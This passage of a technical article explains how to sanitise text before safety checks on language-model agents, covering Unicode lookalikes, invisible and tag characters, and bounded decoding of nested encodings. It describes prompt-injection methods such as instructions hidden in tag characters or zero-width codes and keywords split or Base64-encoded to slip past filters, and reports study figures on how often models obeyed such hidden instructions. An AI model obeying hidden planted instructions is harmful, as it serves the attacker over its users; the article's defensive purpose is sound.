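The post called these entries of confusables.txt wrong. paultendo withdrew that claim in a follow-up, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, explaining that the entries are correct about what a character looks like, whereas NFKC records which character it is. The order changes the final skeleton only for the long s. The thirty styled characters end up with the same skeleton either way, because the file also maps the plain "I" and "1" to "l" and the plain "0" to "O".

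A filter in front of a language model should apply NFKC before computing skeletons, because it needs to check the word the model will recover. For "inveſt", that word is much more likely to be "invest", which NFKC produces, than "inveft", which the skeleton mapping produces without NFKC. A registry of user names can reasonably compute skeletons without NFKC, as the Chromium browser does for domain names, because what matters there is how a name looks to a person.

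A keyword filter that uses both skeletons and case folding misses some words whichever it applies first. The chat server Ergo computes skeletons first because case folding loses some visual information. "Ioan", with a capital "I", has the skeleton "loan", but folding first turns it into "ioan", which no longer matches "loan". In a keyword filter, though, Ergo's order misses "FUNDING", because its skeleton "FUNDlNG" folds to "fundlng" and doesn't match a rule for "funding". The filter should therefore compute a key each way and accept a match on either.

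### Detecting mixed scripts

Software can also check whether a string mixes scripts, since few honest writers put a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. Unicode lists the scripts in which each character occurs, and the software computes the intersection of these sets for all the characters in the string. If the intersection is empty, the string is mixed-script. For example, "fundіng" is mixed-script because six of its letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic. Japanese normally combines three scripts, so the Unicode Consortium adds a joint entry for it, with similar entries for Korean and Chinese.

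Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as belonging to every script, so "Circ1e", with a digit for the "l", passes as Latin. So does a word in mathematical letters, which is another reason to apply NFKC first. The test also can't detect a word written entirely in letters from another script, such as the Cyrillic "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope". Comparing skeletons does match it to "scope", but it also matches some short Russian words to English ones, such as "сор" ("litter") to "cop".

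The standard grades strings by how much mixing they contain, from strictest to loosest:

| Restriction level | What one string may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | only ASCII characters | funding |
| Single Script | one script | Москва |
| Highly Restrictive | also Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Tシャツ (Japanese for "T-shirt") |
| Moderately Restrictive | also Latin with one other script in wide use, except Cyrillic and Greek | ה-GPS (Hebrew for "the GPS") |
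| Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | also characters that the application doesn't allow in identifiers | I♥NY |

Spaces are not identifier characters, so these levels make sense for single words. If a developer applied them to a whole message, every Russian message that mentions an iPhone would fail.

### Whom a "reject mixed scripts" rule burdens

Even when applied word by word, a rule that rejects mixed scripts blocks ordinary words for people who write in another script and borrow abbreviations in Latin letters. It doesn't affect most English speakers. A single-script rule rejects the Japanese word for "T-shirt". The Moderately Restrictive level allows that word but still rejects "USB-кабель", the ordinary Russian for "USB cable". At that level, the Unicode Consortium doesn't allow Cyrillic or Greek to be mixed with Latin because they share so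 many letter shapes with it.

A mixed-script test also flags scientific text such as "α-helix" and "kΩ", which mix Greek with Latin. The micro sign "µ" (U+00B5) counts as belonging to every script until NFKC turns it into the Greek letter "μ" (U+03BC), so "5 µm" passes the test before normalization and fails it afterwards.

The benefit also varies by script. Nemecek and colleagues applied the Highly Restrictive level to each word without normalizing first, and 94 to 98% of the capacity for hidden substitutions remained in Latin, Arabic and East Asian text. About 65% remained in the Indian and South-East Asian scripts, whose lookalikes come mostly from closely related scripts. A mixed-script test therefore adds little for Latin text unless NFKC has already removed the fullwidth and mathematical variants.

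It seems better to inspect a mixed-script word more closely than to reject it outright. The Unicode Consortium gives similar advice for looking up names, treating a questionable character as one factor among many. A filter could compute the skeleton of each mixed-script word and flag the word only if the skeleton matches an entry on a list, which "USB-кабель" would not.

### Stripping accents

Lookalike tables do nothing about "f̶u̶n̶d̶i̶n̶g̶", in which a combining stroke follows each letter. Some pipelines therefore strip accents: they apply NFKD, delete all combining marks and recompose the rest with NFC. This recovers "funding" and also clears away the tall stacks of accents that people use to make text look corrupted. But Unicode uses combining marks for much more than decoration:

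- "Müller" becomes "Muller", a different surname. "Łódź" becomes "Łodz", with the first letter intact because "Ł" has no decomposition.
- Russian "й" becomes "и", a different letter.
- Hindi writes many vowels as combining marks. "मेरे" ("my") becomes "मर" ("die").
- "≠" becomes "=", because Unicode decomposes it into an equals sign and a stroke.

Limiting accents does less damage than removing them. The standard suggests forbidding more than four marks in a row, or the same mark twice in a row. That would stop the tall stacks but not "f̶u̶n̶d̶i̶n̶g̶", which has only one mark per letter. A keyword filter can also check a copy of the text without accents, as long as accents are removed from the keywords too.

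### Digits and spaced letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* notes that a disguise meant to fool people can be very approximate, such as the digit "1" for the letter "l". Some filters undo such spellings by mapping 0 to "o", 1 to "i" or "l", 3 to "e", 4 to "a", 5 to "s" and 7 to "t". *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) audits a defence that has separate steps for digits and lookalikes.

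When a filter maps digits back to letters, "1" can stand for "i", as in "fund1ng", or "l", as in "1oan", so the filter has to try both. A bigger problem is that the mapping also changes genuine numbers. If "1" becomes "l", an invoice for 1055 dollars contains the word "loss". translit doesn't map digits at all because they are so common in technical text, where the model name "gpt-4o" would become "gpt-ao". A developer who wants this mapping could restrict it to words that contain both letters and digits, which leaves the invoice amount unchanged. The model name would still become "gpt-ao". That does no harm in a key used only for matching, since no rule is likely to look for "gpt-ao", but it would do harm in the text that a classifier or the agent's model receives.

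Spaced letters need a rule about layout, such as joining any run of four or more single letters. This turns "f u n d i n g" into "funding", but it also joins the occasional list of initials. Deleting every space is simpler and catches more, but it also creates words that nobody wrote. For example, "a fun dinghy" becomes "afundinghy", which contains "funding".

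## Removing control characters and invisible characters

NFKC keeps the invisible tag character in "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding", so a separate step has to remove it. That step is complicated because invisible characters are scattered across Unicode and many have legitimate uses. Deleting one also joins the text on either side of it, which can create a string that wasn't there before.

### The classes

Unicode assigns every code point a general category, written as a two-letter code such as Lu for uppercase letters. Many filters select characters by category, but control and invisible characters don't all belong to the same one.

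| Class | Code points | Category | Legitimate use | Does NFKC change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 controls and delete | U+0000–U+001F, U+007F | Cc | tabs, line breaks | no |
| C1 controls | U+0080–U+009F | Cc | a line break from IBM systems (U+0085) | no |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B–U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Cf | word boundaries, joining of letters | no |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Cf | hyphenation | no |
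| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Cf | mixing Arabic or Hebrew with other scripts | no |
| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Cf | three flag emoji | no |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Mn | emoji style, shapes of Chinese characters | no |
| Fillers | U+115F, U+1160, U+3164, U+FFA0 | Lo | incomplete Korean syllables | the last two become U+1160 |
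| Lone surrogates | U+D800–U+DFFF | Cs | none | no |

*Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, describes most of these classes. Control characters come from older standards for terminals and printers, and Unicode largely leaves their meaning to the application. Text needs a few of them, including line breaks. A filter that deletes the whole category Cc joins the last word of each line to the first word of the next. A filter should instead keep the tab, line feed and carriage return, and replace the rarer white-space controls (vertical tab, form feed and next line) with line feeds.

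Agents that run command-line tools also receive the escape character, U+001B, in the tools' output. It starts short codes that set colours and styles, such as escape followed by "[1m" for bold. A filter for tool output has to delete the whole code, because deleting only the escape character leaves the rest behind. If "funding" turns bold halfway through, for example, it becomes "fun[1mding".

C1 controls mostly reach web text by accident. The usual Windows character set for Western languages has a curly apostrophe at hexadecimal 92, and software that wrongly decodes such text as the older Latin-1 turns the apostrophe into the control character U+0092. Deleting that character changes "we’ll" to "well".

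The zero-width space marks word boundaries in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words. The word joiner (U+2060) prevents a line break. U+FEFF was once used for this too, but it is now mainly the byte order mark, a signature at the start of a file, and it ends up in the middle of text when programs join files without removing it. The soft hyphen shows where a long word may break at the end of a line. Web publishers use it in ordinary articles, so a soft hyphen inside a word is weak evidence of an attack, although Microsoft lists it among the characters that spammers have long used to split keywords.

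Bidirectional controls set the display order of text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. A writer can use them to make characters appear in a different order from the stored one, which is the order a model reads. Boucher and Anderson, cited in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, used these controls to hide vulnerabilities in source code. Deleting the controls doesn't change the stored order, so the model loses little. But most controls work in pairs, and a filter that deletes only one of a pair can scramble the display of the rest of the paragraph.

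Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a text, deprecated them in version 5.1, and later brought all but one back for flag emoji. The Welsh flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by tag letters spelling "gbwls" and a closing tag. Tag characters can also hide text. In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* presented a text file that looked like an empty pair of brackets but had twelve tag characters between them, spelling "Language Log". Some readers saw gibberish because their browsers guessed the wrong encoding.

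A variation selector selects how the preceding character appears. For example, U+FE0F after a heart symbol selects the colour emoji. Selectors have an effect only in combinations on three official lists. Elsewhere they are invisible, which makes them attractive for storing data. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed stricter rules for the Unicode standard because developers of outside specifications wanted to use selectors for invisible metadata.

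Fillers stand in for a missing part of a Korean syllable. They are the only class in the table that NFKC changes. NFKC converts both U+3164 and U+FFA0 to U+1160, which is also invisible, so a filter that runs after NFKC and looks only for U+3164 will miss the converted characters.

Surrogates have meaning only in UTF-16 pairs. A lone surrogate usually comes from software that cut a string in the middle of an emoji, but an attacker can also send one deliberately using a JSON escape code.

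### Four ways to select what to remove

The shortest filter deletes every character in category Cf, "format". It takes one line of Python, because the standard library can look up a character's category. This removes zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and the assigned tag characters, but it misses every variation selector, because Unicode classifies those as combining marks in category Mn, "nonspacing mark". Adding Mn to the filter would also delete combining accents and many Hindi vowel signs.

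A better basis is the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks the code points that NFKC_Casefold removes. The two filters differ on more than variation selectors:

| Character | Category | Filter on Cf | Filter on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Cf | deletes | deletes |
| Tag letter A (U+E0041) | Cf | deletes | deletes |
| Variation selector (U+FE0F) | Mn | misses | deletes |
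| Korean filler (U+3164) | Lo | misses | deletes |
| Empty place in the tag block (U+E0002) | Cn (unassigned) | misses | deletes |
| Arabic year sign (U+0601), visible | Cf | deletes | keeps |
| Null (U+0000) | Cc | misses | misses |
| Blank Braille pattern (U+2800) | So (symbol) | misses | misses |

The Arabic year sign, which fonts draw together with the digits of a year, is one visible character in Cf, so a filter on Cf deletes it from legitimate text. The same filter deletes three annotation characters, U+FFF9 to U+FFFB, which mark where a note begins and ends inside a sentence. Without them, the note runs into the surrounding text, and the Unicode Consortium says this can make the text unreadable or even give it "an opposite meaning".

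The property also covers code points that Unicode has reserved for future invisible characters, as the Unicode Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points* explains. All 4,096 code points from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF have the property, though only 337 hold a character so far. A filter that uses the property therefore needs fewer updates. The Unicode Consortium publishes the full list in DerivedCoreProperties.txt. JavaScript's regular expressions can test for the property directly, but Python's standard library can't, which may be why so many Python filters use categories.

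Even this property is not enough on its own, because it doesn't cover control characters, lone surrogates or the blank Braille pattern, which is a legitimate symbol with no dots. A reasonable filter for an inspection copy would delete every character with the property, along with a short list of blank symbols, and handle control characters and surrogates separately.

Many developers write out explicit ranges instead. Such a filter is easy to read and gives the same result with any Unicode library, but it misses any character the developer forgets to include. For example, a filter that lists U+200B to U+200D misses the direction marks at U+200E and U+200F.

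An allowlist instead specifies which characters may stay. A draft of PRECIS by Saint-Andre, an internet framework for strings such as user names, forbids any code point that its rules don't explicitly allow. An allowlist stops invisible characters that nobody thought of, but it also stops new letters and emoji until somebody updates it. IANA's *PRECIS Derived Property Value* (2015), a registry of the resulting decisions, disallows the variation selectors from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. It is based on Unicode 6.3, from 2013, so software that followed it strictly would reject every character added since. This would be tolerable for account names but unworkable for an agent that reads the web.

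### How one removal pass can create a new tag character

Software that stores text as UTF-16, as Java does, has a further problem. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post by security engineers at Amazon, examines a Java function that people often recommend for deleting tag characters. It goes through the string once and copies every code point outside the tag block to the output. The post tests it on four UTF-16 units:

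| Stage | UTF-16 units | How Java reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Input | DB40 DB40 DC01 DC01 | a lone surrogate, U+E0001, another lone surrogate |
| After one pass | DB40 DC01 | U+E0001 |
| After two passes | none | an empty string |

DB40 followed by DC01 is the surrogate pair for the tag character U+E0001. In the input, only the two middle units form such a pair. The function deletes them but keeps the lone surrogates on either side, which are then adjacent and form a new U+E0001, the character the function was supposed to remove.

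The corrected Java function repeats the pass until the string stops changing, and it also deletes lone surrogates. Either change would fix this input. Repetition alone can be slow because each pass removes only the innermost pair. A string of 10,000 copies of DB40 followed by 10,000 copies of DC01 would need 10,000 passes. Deleting lone surrogates during the first pass leaves nothing that could join, so a second pass only confirms that there is nothing left to remove. AWS also deletes them because many models can combine two adjacent lone surrogates into a tag character.

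The published code needs some care. The original function keeps a code point if it is less than or equal to E0000 or greater than or equal to E007F, so it misses both ends of the block. U+E0000 has no character, but U+E007F is the closing tag. The corrected function has the right boundaries and a different bug. It tests for surrogates with this expression:

```
Character.isSurrogate((char)cp)
```

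A Java "char" has 16 bits, so the conversion keeps only the last four hexadecimal digits of the code point. U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, becomes D800 and looks like a surrogate. The function therefore deletes every character whose code point ends in D800 to DFFF, including 2,048 Chinese characters and most of the symbols for writing sign languages. It would also delete 2,048 of the 11,328 characters of the ancient Chinese Seal script, which the Unicode Consortium accepted for version 18.0. The function keeps common emoji because their code points end in other digits. Comparing the full code point with D800 and DFFF fixes the bug.

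The Python version compares the full code point. It needs only one pass, because Python strings are sequences of code points and adjacent lone surrogates don't combine. Its comment starts with "//" instead of "#", so the code won't run as written.

AWS also suggests a Guardrails setting to block text containing tag characters, and supplies sample phrases to define them. Five of the samples are surrogate pairs such as DB40 DD41, which encodes U+E0141, a variation selector. The tag letter A is DB40 DC41. Guardrails also uses a description to define the topic, so it is unclear how much these errors matter, but a developer who copies the setting should correct the pairs and test it.

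### Delete, replace or reject

A filter can delete the characters it finds, replace them with a visible mark (normally U+FFFD, the replacement character "�"), or reject the whole text.

*Unicode Security Considerations* (Unicode Technical Report 36), published by the Unicode Consortium, gives the classic argument against deletion. The report has not been maintained since 2014, and newer standards have replaced parts of it. In its example, a gateway that blocks the word "delete" lets "deXlete" through. The X stands for a noncharacter, one of 66 code points that Unicode permanently reserves for internal use. If a later program silently drops the X, the forbidden word appears behind the gateway. The Unicode Consortium recommends replacing invalid sequences with U+FFFD because it has no special meaning in programming languages or data formats, so at worst a program fails to parse the text.

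This is still the prevailing view. The current standard advises against deleting noncharacters for the same reason, and Sivonen (2018) argued in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* that filtering out an invalid unit is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting U+FFFD. Replacement would have prevented the AWS bug, because a "�" in place of the deleted tag would have kept the two lone surrogates apart.

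These warnings are about deletion after a check. An agent's pipeline cleans the text first, so the check runs on the joined text, which helps when someone has split a keyword. Deleting the invisible character turns "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding" into "funding", which a pattern rule can find, while replacing it gives "fun�ding", which the rule can't find. Technical Report 36's warning still applies to programs that run later, because one of them could delete a character that the cleaning kept and join a split keyword after the check.

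If a web page hides an instruction in tag characters, it is better to convert each one to the ASCII character it mirrors in the inspection copy, so that the safety check can read the instruction. Deleting the tag characters would make that copy look harmless, while a model that receives the original page would still get the instruction. Conversion also puts a space in the split word ("fun ding"), so a keyword filter needs the version with deletions as well.

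Rejecting the input is the simplest choice, and it suits code points that should never appear in the text, such as lone surrogates in a tool's JSON output. It would be a poor response to soft hyphens or a stray byte order mark, because an agent that refused every page containing one would fail on much of the ordinary web.

A sanitizer may replace some characters and delete others. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a sanitizer in a hardened version of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The sanitizer replaces C0 controls with U+FFFD and deletes nine bidirectional controls and five zero-width characters. The description doesn't mention C1 controls, soft hyphens, tag characters or variation selectors, so a sentence hidden in tag characters would presumably reach the model.

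The description exempts only the tab among C0 controls. Taken literally, this means the sanitizer also replaces line feeds, turning a page into a single line. Two later steps would then match little, because they look for lines that start with a role name such as "system:" and for lines made of three backticks, which mark the edges of a code block. The code may well treat line feeds more sensibly than its description. The backtick step also inserts a zero-width character, so an invisible-character filter placed after the sanitizer would remove that character and undo part of the sanitizer's work.

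Replacing line feeds makes sense in the program's audit log, where each line is one record. Metere found during testing that a line feed inside a logged message could forge an extra record, and the log now replaces all C0 controls with U+FFFD. The visible mark lets a person reading the log see that something was in the message.

### What Microsoft saw in email

Microsoft has the best data on how often tag characters appear in practice. Its researchers wrote a rule to find emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The first version flagged any code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F and kept flagging ordinary messages, all of which contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those three emoji, most of the remaining hits were also harmless, coming from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding examples of the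 technique.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026, more than 1.3 million the next day and 2.37 million on 26 February. The senders used about 150 domains with names such as "yourlocfunding" and sent almost nothing at weekends. Volumes fell by roughly 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. The researchers found no hidden instructions in a sample of the emails. The emails were business-loan phishing messages that used tag characters only to split words such as "funding".

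Other layers of the email service, such as sender reputation and trained spam classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages without depending on the tag characters. The service can also take a picture of an email and read the visible text from it, which puts a split word back together without any list of invisible characters. (A picture can't show hidden sentences, so this wouldn't protect an AI assistant from them.)

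The 99% figure is encouraging for email but provides little evidence about agents. The campaign came from bulk senders with recognisable domains and links, mostly through one block of internet addresses. An agent reading an unfamiliar web page or a tool's output seldom has such evidence and relies much more on the text.

Apart from the three flags, tag characters are rare in legitimate email, so a filter that deletes them from an agent's input should also report them. Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong sign of an anomaly. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the senders abused, told Microsoft that it already treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious.

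### Whether models follow invisible text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* measured how often models follow hidden instructions, using 30 trivia questions that each contained an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. Half of the disguised versions encoded the instruction in tag characters, and half used a code made of two zero-width characters. The prompts ranged from no hint about decoding to full decoding rules, and some added wording typical of an attack. Each model ran with and without a tool for executing Python code, and the study graded 8,308 answers.

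The compliance rate is the share of disguised questions for which the model gave only the hidden answer:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool raised compliance sharply for every model except GPT-4o-mini. But these averages include many prompts that told the model about the hidden text. When the prompt gave no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0 and 11% with it. An attacker who controls only a web page can't add hints to the developer's instructions, so the no-hint figures are more relevant to that attack. An attacker who can also write a tool's description might get compliance closer to the higher averages.

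Models from the two companies were most vulnerable to different types of character. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. A filter that handles only one type may therefore protect one model well and another hardly at all, and an agent's exposure can change when its developer switches models.

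None of the five models is current, and the instructions were harmless, such as a request to reply with a particular word. The results show that the models could read the hidden instructions and often followed them. The results don't measure how often real attacks succeed. The attack-like wording lowered compliance for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%.

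### Persian, Indic scripts and joined emoji

Removing every invisible character from the model's input would solve this problem but damage text in some languages. For example, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two letters from connecting, and Persian spelling requires it after the second letter of "می‌خواهم" ("I want"). Without it the word becomes "میخواهم", which Persian readers will understand but consider a spelling mistake.

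In Indic scripts, a sign called a virama removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often fuses the consonant with the next one. A non-joiner after the virama prevents the fusion, and a zero-width joiner (U+200D) indicates a particular partial form. These differences can be part of a word's spelling, as in the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, which has a joiner in its first word. The Unicode Consortium warns that "blind filtering" of the two characters can erase distinctions that matter to readers.

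Removing invisible characters also breaks some emoji. When a filter deletes the joiners, a family emoji splits into separate people, and the rainbow flag becomes a white flag next to a rainbow. The flags of England and Scotland both become the same black flag, so a list of football results that identifies teams only by flag would no longer distinguish the two. This damage is acceptable in the input to a safety check, but it may not be in the input to the agent's main model, especially if the model has to edit and save a Persian document.

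Narrower rules can preserve most legitimate uses. The Unicode Consortium's standard on security mechanisms restricts where joiners and non-joiners may appear in identifiers. Roughly, a non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either a joiner or a non-joiner may follow a virama. A joiner between two emoji needs a separate exception.

The proposal by Freytag and colleagues covers all default-ignorable characters. It calls one "misplaced" if it meets any of eight criteria:

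- a variation selector that doesn't directly follow a character it could modify
- a tag character outside a valid flag sequence
- the same invisible character twice in a row, except inside a tag sequence
- a Korean filler with no Korean letter beside it
- a musical control with no musical symbol beside it
- a shorthand control with no shorthand character beside it
- a combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) that isn't between letters or accents
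- any unassigned or deprecated character

Under the proposal, software should display a misplaced character as a missing glyph, usually a small box, instead of ignoring it. Prompt injection is one of the proposal's reasons for this. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced revised text on variation sequences in the sections that the proposal was meant to change.

These criteria would catch a sentence hidden in tag characters, a long run of variation selectors, and the zero-width code in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, which repeats the same character many times in a row. They do not affect the Welsh flag, Persian spelling or the family emoji.

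The eight criteria don't reliably catch split words. They flag the tag character in "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding", but not a single zero-width space in the same position. They also miss a variation selector after the "n", because the first criterion accepts any letter as a character that a selector could modify, even if the combination is on none of the official lists. Checking those lists would catch the selector. The zero-width space is harder to catch because it is legitimate between Thai words, so a filter would need to detect that "funding" isn't Thai.

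The narrow rule therefore suits text sent to the model, where a stray zero-width space does little harm but deleting a joiner may corrupt a word. Deleting every default-ignorable character is safer for a copy used only for keyword filtering. Even Persian keywords will still match if the same characters are deleted from the filter's keyword list.

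## Decoding nested encodings within fixed limits

Neither NFKC nor the removal of invisible characters changes "ZnVuZGluZw==", because the string is plain ASCII. It must be decoded before a safety check can find "funding", and guards seldom decode such text by themselves. In the cipher tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts. They note that an earlier system, DecipherGuard, fixed much of this weakness by decoding prompts before classifying them.

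Decoding involves more guesswork than the other cleaning steps. Software can look up whether a character is invisible, but it cannot look up whether "password" is a word or six bytes encoded in Base64. Text may also be encoded more than once. Bounded decoding tries many possibilities, up to a fixed limit.

### Five common encodings

| Encoding | "funding" | Length | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
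| Percent-encoding | `%66%75%6E%64%69%6E%67` | 21 | web addresses |
| HTML entities | `&#102;&#117;&#110;&#100;&#105;&#110;&#103;` | 42 | web pages |
| Backslash escapes | `\u0066\u0075\u006E\u0064\u0069\u006E\u0067` | 42 | JSON, program code |
| Hexadecimal | `66756E64696E67` | 14 | checksums, keys |
| Base64 | `ZnVuZGluZw==` | 12 | email attachments |

Percent-encoding works on bytes, so "é" needs two codes, `%C3%A9`. A decoder has to collect neighbouring bytes before it converts them to characters, or the "é" will come out as "Ã©".

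HTML entities represent code points instead. Each can use a decimal number, a hexadecimal number (`&#x66;`) or one of more than two thousand names, such as `&lt;` for "<".

Backslash escapes vary between languages. In JSON, an escape such as `\u0066` stands for one UTF-16 code unit, so most emoji need two escapes. Python also accepts `\x66` and the octal form `\146`, which JSON doesn't allow.

Hexadecimal uses two digits per byte and has no marker to show where it begins.

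Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. The bytes of "fun" are 01100110 01110101 01101110. The same bits in groups of six are 011001 100111 010101 101110, or 25, 39, 21 and 46 in decimal. The encoder looks these numbers up in an alphabet of A–Z, a–z, 0–9, "+" and "/", which gives "ZnVu". If the input's length in bytes isn't a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last group with zero bits and equals signs. The final "g" of "funding" therefore becomes "Zw==".

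This grouping means that a keyword list can't rely on a single Base64 form of each word. "funding" becomes "ZnVuZGluZw==", but with a space in front it becomes "IGZ1bmRpbmc=". A decoder also has to start at the right character, so it may need to try four starting positions if someone attaches Base64 directly to a word.

### The algorithm

The following pseudocode looks for encoded spans, decodes them, and checks every version of the text that results.

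```
inspect(text):
    first = clean(text)
    queue = [(first, 0)]        # a version and its depth
    seen = {first}
    complete = true

    while queue is not empty:
        version, depth = take the oldest entry from queue
        if check(version) is "harmful":
            return "block"

        for each decoder:
            new = version
            for each span in decoder.find(version):
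                result = decoder.decode(span)
                if plausible(result):
                    replace span with result in new
            new = clean(new)

            if new is in seen:
                skip to the next decoder
            if depth = MAX_DEPTH or size(new) > MAX_SIZE
                    or count(seen) = MAX_VERSIONS:
                complete = false
                skip to the next decoder
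            add new to seen
            add (new, depth + 1) to queue

    if complete: return "pass"
    return "limit reached"
```

The function `clean` applies NFKC and removes invisible characters. It runs before the first decoding because the decoder would otherwise miss a percent code written with a fullwidth percent sign (U+FF05). It runs again after each decoding because the output can contain new characters that need to be normalized or removed. For example, `fun%E2%80%8Bding` decodes to "funding" with a zero-width space after the "fun".

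Each version is a complete text in which one decoder has replaced all the spans it recognised. This keeps decoded words in context, so the check can recognise an instruction that is half plain text and half Base64. Because each round uses one decoder, depth counts rounds of decoding rather than nested layers. A text with hexadecimal in one sentence and Base64 in the next needs two rounds, although neither encoding contains the other.

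When a decoder changes a version of the text, the algorithm keeps the earlier version too. If it kept only the latest version, a wrong guess about the encoding could destroy a keyword that was visible in the original.

### "Funding" under two layers

Strings like "ZnVuZGluZw%3D%3D" appear in real web addresses, where software often percent-encodes the equals signs at the end of a Base64 value.

| Depth | Decoder | Version | Length |
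|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | `ZnVuZGluZw%3D%3D` | 16 |
| 1 | percent-encoding | `ZnVuZGluZw==` | 12 |
| 2 | Base64 | `funding` | 7 |

A rule for "funding" matches at depth 2. Without such a rule, the search continues but finds no more encoded layers. A lenient Base64 decoder can decode "funding" itself, but the first three bytes are 7E E9 DD, which aren't valid UTF-8, so the plausibility test rejects the result.

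The two decoders can also run in the other order. At depth 0, the Base64 decoder reads the ten characters "ZnVuZGluZw". A strict decoder rejects them because ten isn't a multiple of four. A decoder that accepts missing padding returns "funding%3D%3D", and the rule matches one round earlier.

### How many versions, and when the search ends

Suppose a pipeline has seven decoders, the number in the layered defence that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, and applies them to a depth of three. Each decoder can produce a new version of the text, and each new version can be decoded in seven more ways, so there can be up to 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400 versions, including the original. A depth of four raises the maximum to 2,801, and a depth of five raises it to 19,608.

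Most texts produce far fewer versions than the maximum because most decoders find nothing to decode. The record of versions already seen reduces the number further by excluding duplicates. If a text contains seven spans side by side, each in a different encoding, the order of decoding doesn't affect the result, so decoding to depth three produces only 64 distinct versions (1 + 7 + 21 + 35). Nesting can raise the number, and an attacker may nest encodings deliberately to slow the check down.

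The safety check usually takes far longer than the decoding. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fast prompt filter, reports that Llama Guard 2 takes 255 milliseconds per request. At that speed, checking 400 versions would take 102 seconds. A more practical design runs fast pattern rules on every version and sends the classifier only the original and the few versions that contain new readable text.

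With the five encodings in the table, the search would end even without a depth limit, because every decoding shortens the text. Decoding a Base64 layer removes at least a quarter of the characters, so a 10,000-character string made up entirely of Base64 can hold at most about 32 layers.

This argument has two exceptions. The first is ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It turns "funding" into "shaqvat" without changing its length, and applying it again restores "funding", so a decoder that keeps no record of earlier versions could alternate between the two forever. The second is NFKC normalization between rounds, which can lengthen text. For example, "4oWn" is Base64 for "Ⅷ", the single character for the Roman numeral eight, which NFKC expands back to four characters, "VIII". The search stops there because "VIII" decodes to invalid UTF-8, but another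 string might decode successfully, so it is safer to set a depth limit.

### Decompression bombs

Base64 often contains compressed data, so some pipelines also decompress what they decode. Deflate, the compression method used by gzip and most ZIP files, can expand data to about a thousand times its compressed size, turning one megabyte into a gigabyte. A file built to exploit this is called a decompression bomb. Nesting archives increases the expansion further. A famous example, 42.zip, packs 4.5 petabytes into 42 kilobytes through several layers of archives.

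A size check after decompression comes too late, because the program may already have run out of memory. The decompressor has to produce its output in small pieces and stop as soon as the total passes the limit. It shouldn't rely on a size stated in the file, because the sender wrote that number. The limit also needs to cover all decoded versions together, because 400 versions of one megabyte each would take up 400 megabytes.

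XML poses a similar risk because a document can define its own entities, each made up of several copies of another, so that a few lines expand into gigabytes. A decoder for HTML entities should use HTML's fixed list and ignore such definitions. For many agents, the simplest policy is to leave compressed data compressed and treat it as a file, not as text.

### What to do when a limit is reached

The pseudocode returns "limit reached" separately from "pass" because "limit reached" means the program left some text unchecked. To detect this, the program must run the decoders on the deepest versions too, even though it won't check the output. With 400 versions and seven decoders, this takes up to 2,800 decoder runs.

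If the filter passes text that is still encoded at the depth limit, an attacker who knows the limit can evade the filter by adding one more layer. The extra layer makes the text harder for the model to read unaided, but an agent with a code interpreter can undo any number of layers.

Blocking inputs that exceed the decoding limits works well for short inputs in a known format, such as a tool's parameters. It would cause many false alarms on web pages, which often embed images as Base64, because one photograph can exceed any sensible limit for text. A program can recognise many of these images from their first bytes, send them to an image check and leave them out of the text search. PNG images in Base64, for example, always start with "iVBORw0KGgo".

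Escalation sends the text to a person or to a slower judge model. This is reasonable if it happens rarely, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them. A milder option for an agent reading a web page is to withhold only the span that the decoder couldn't finish and read the rest.

### False decodings

A decoder can recognise valid syntax but not intention, and plenty of ordinary text has valid syntax.

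| Ordinary text | Decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `password` | Base64 | the bytes A5 AB 2C C2 8A DD |
| `also` | Base64 | `j[(` |
| `2026` | hexadecimal | a space and "&" |
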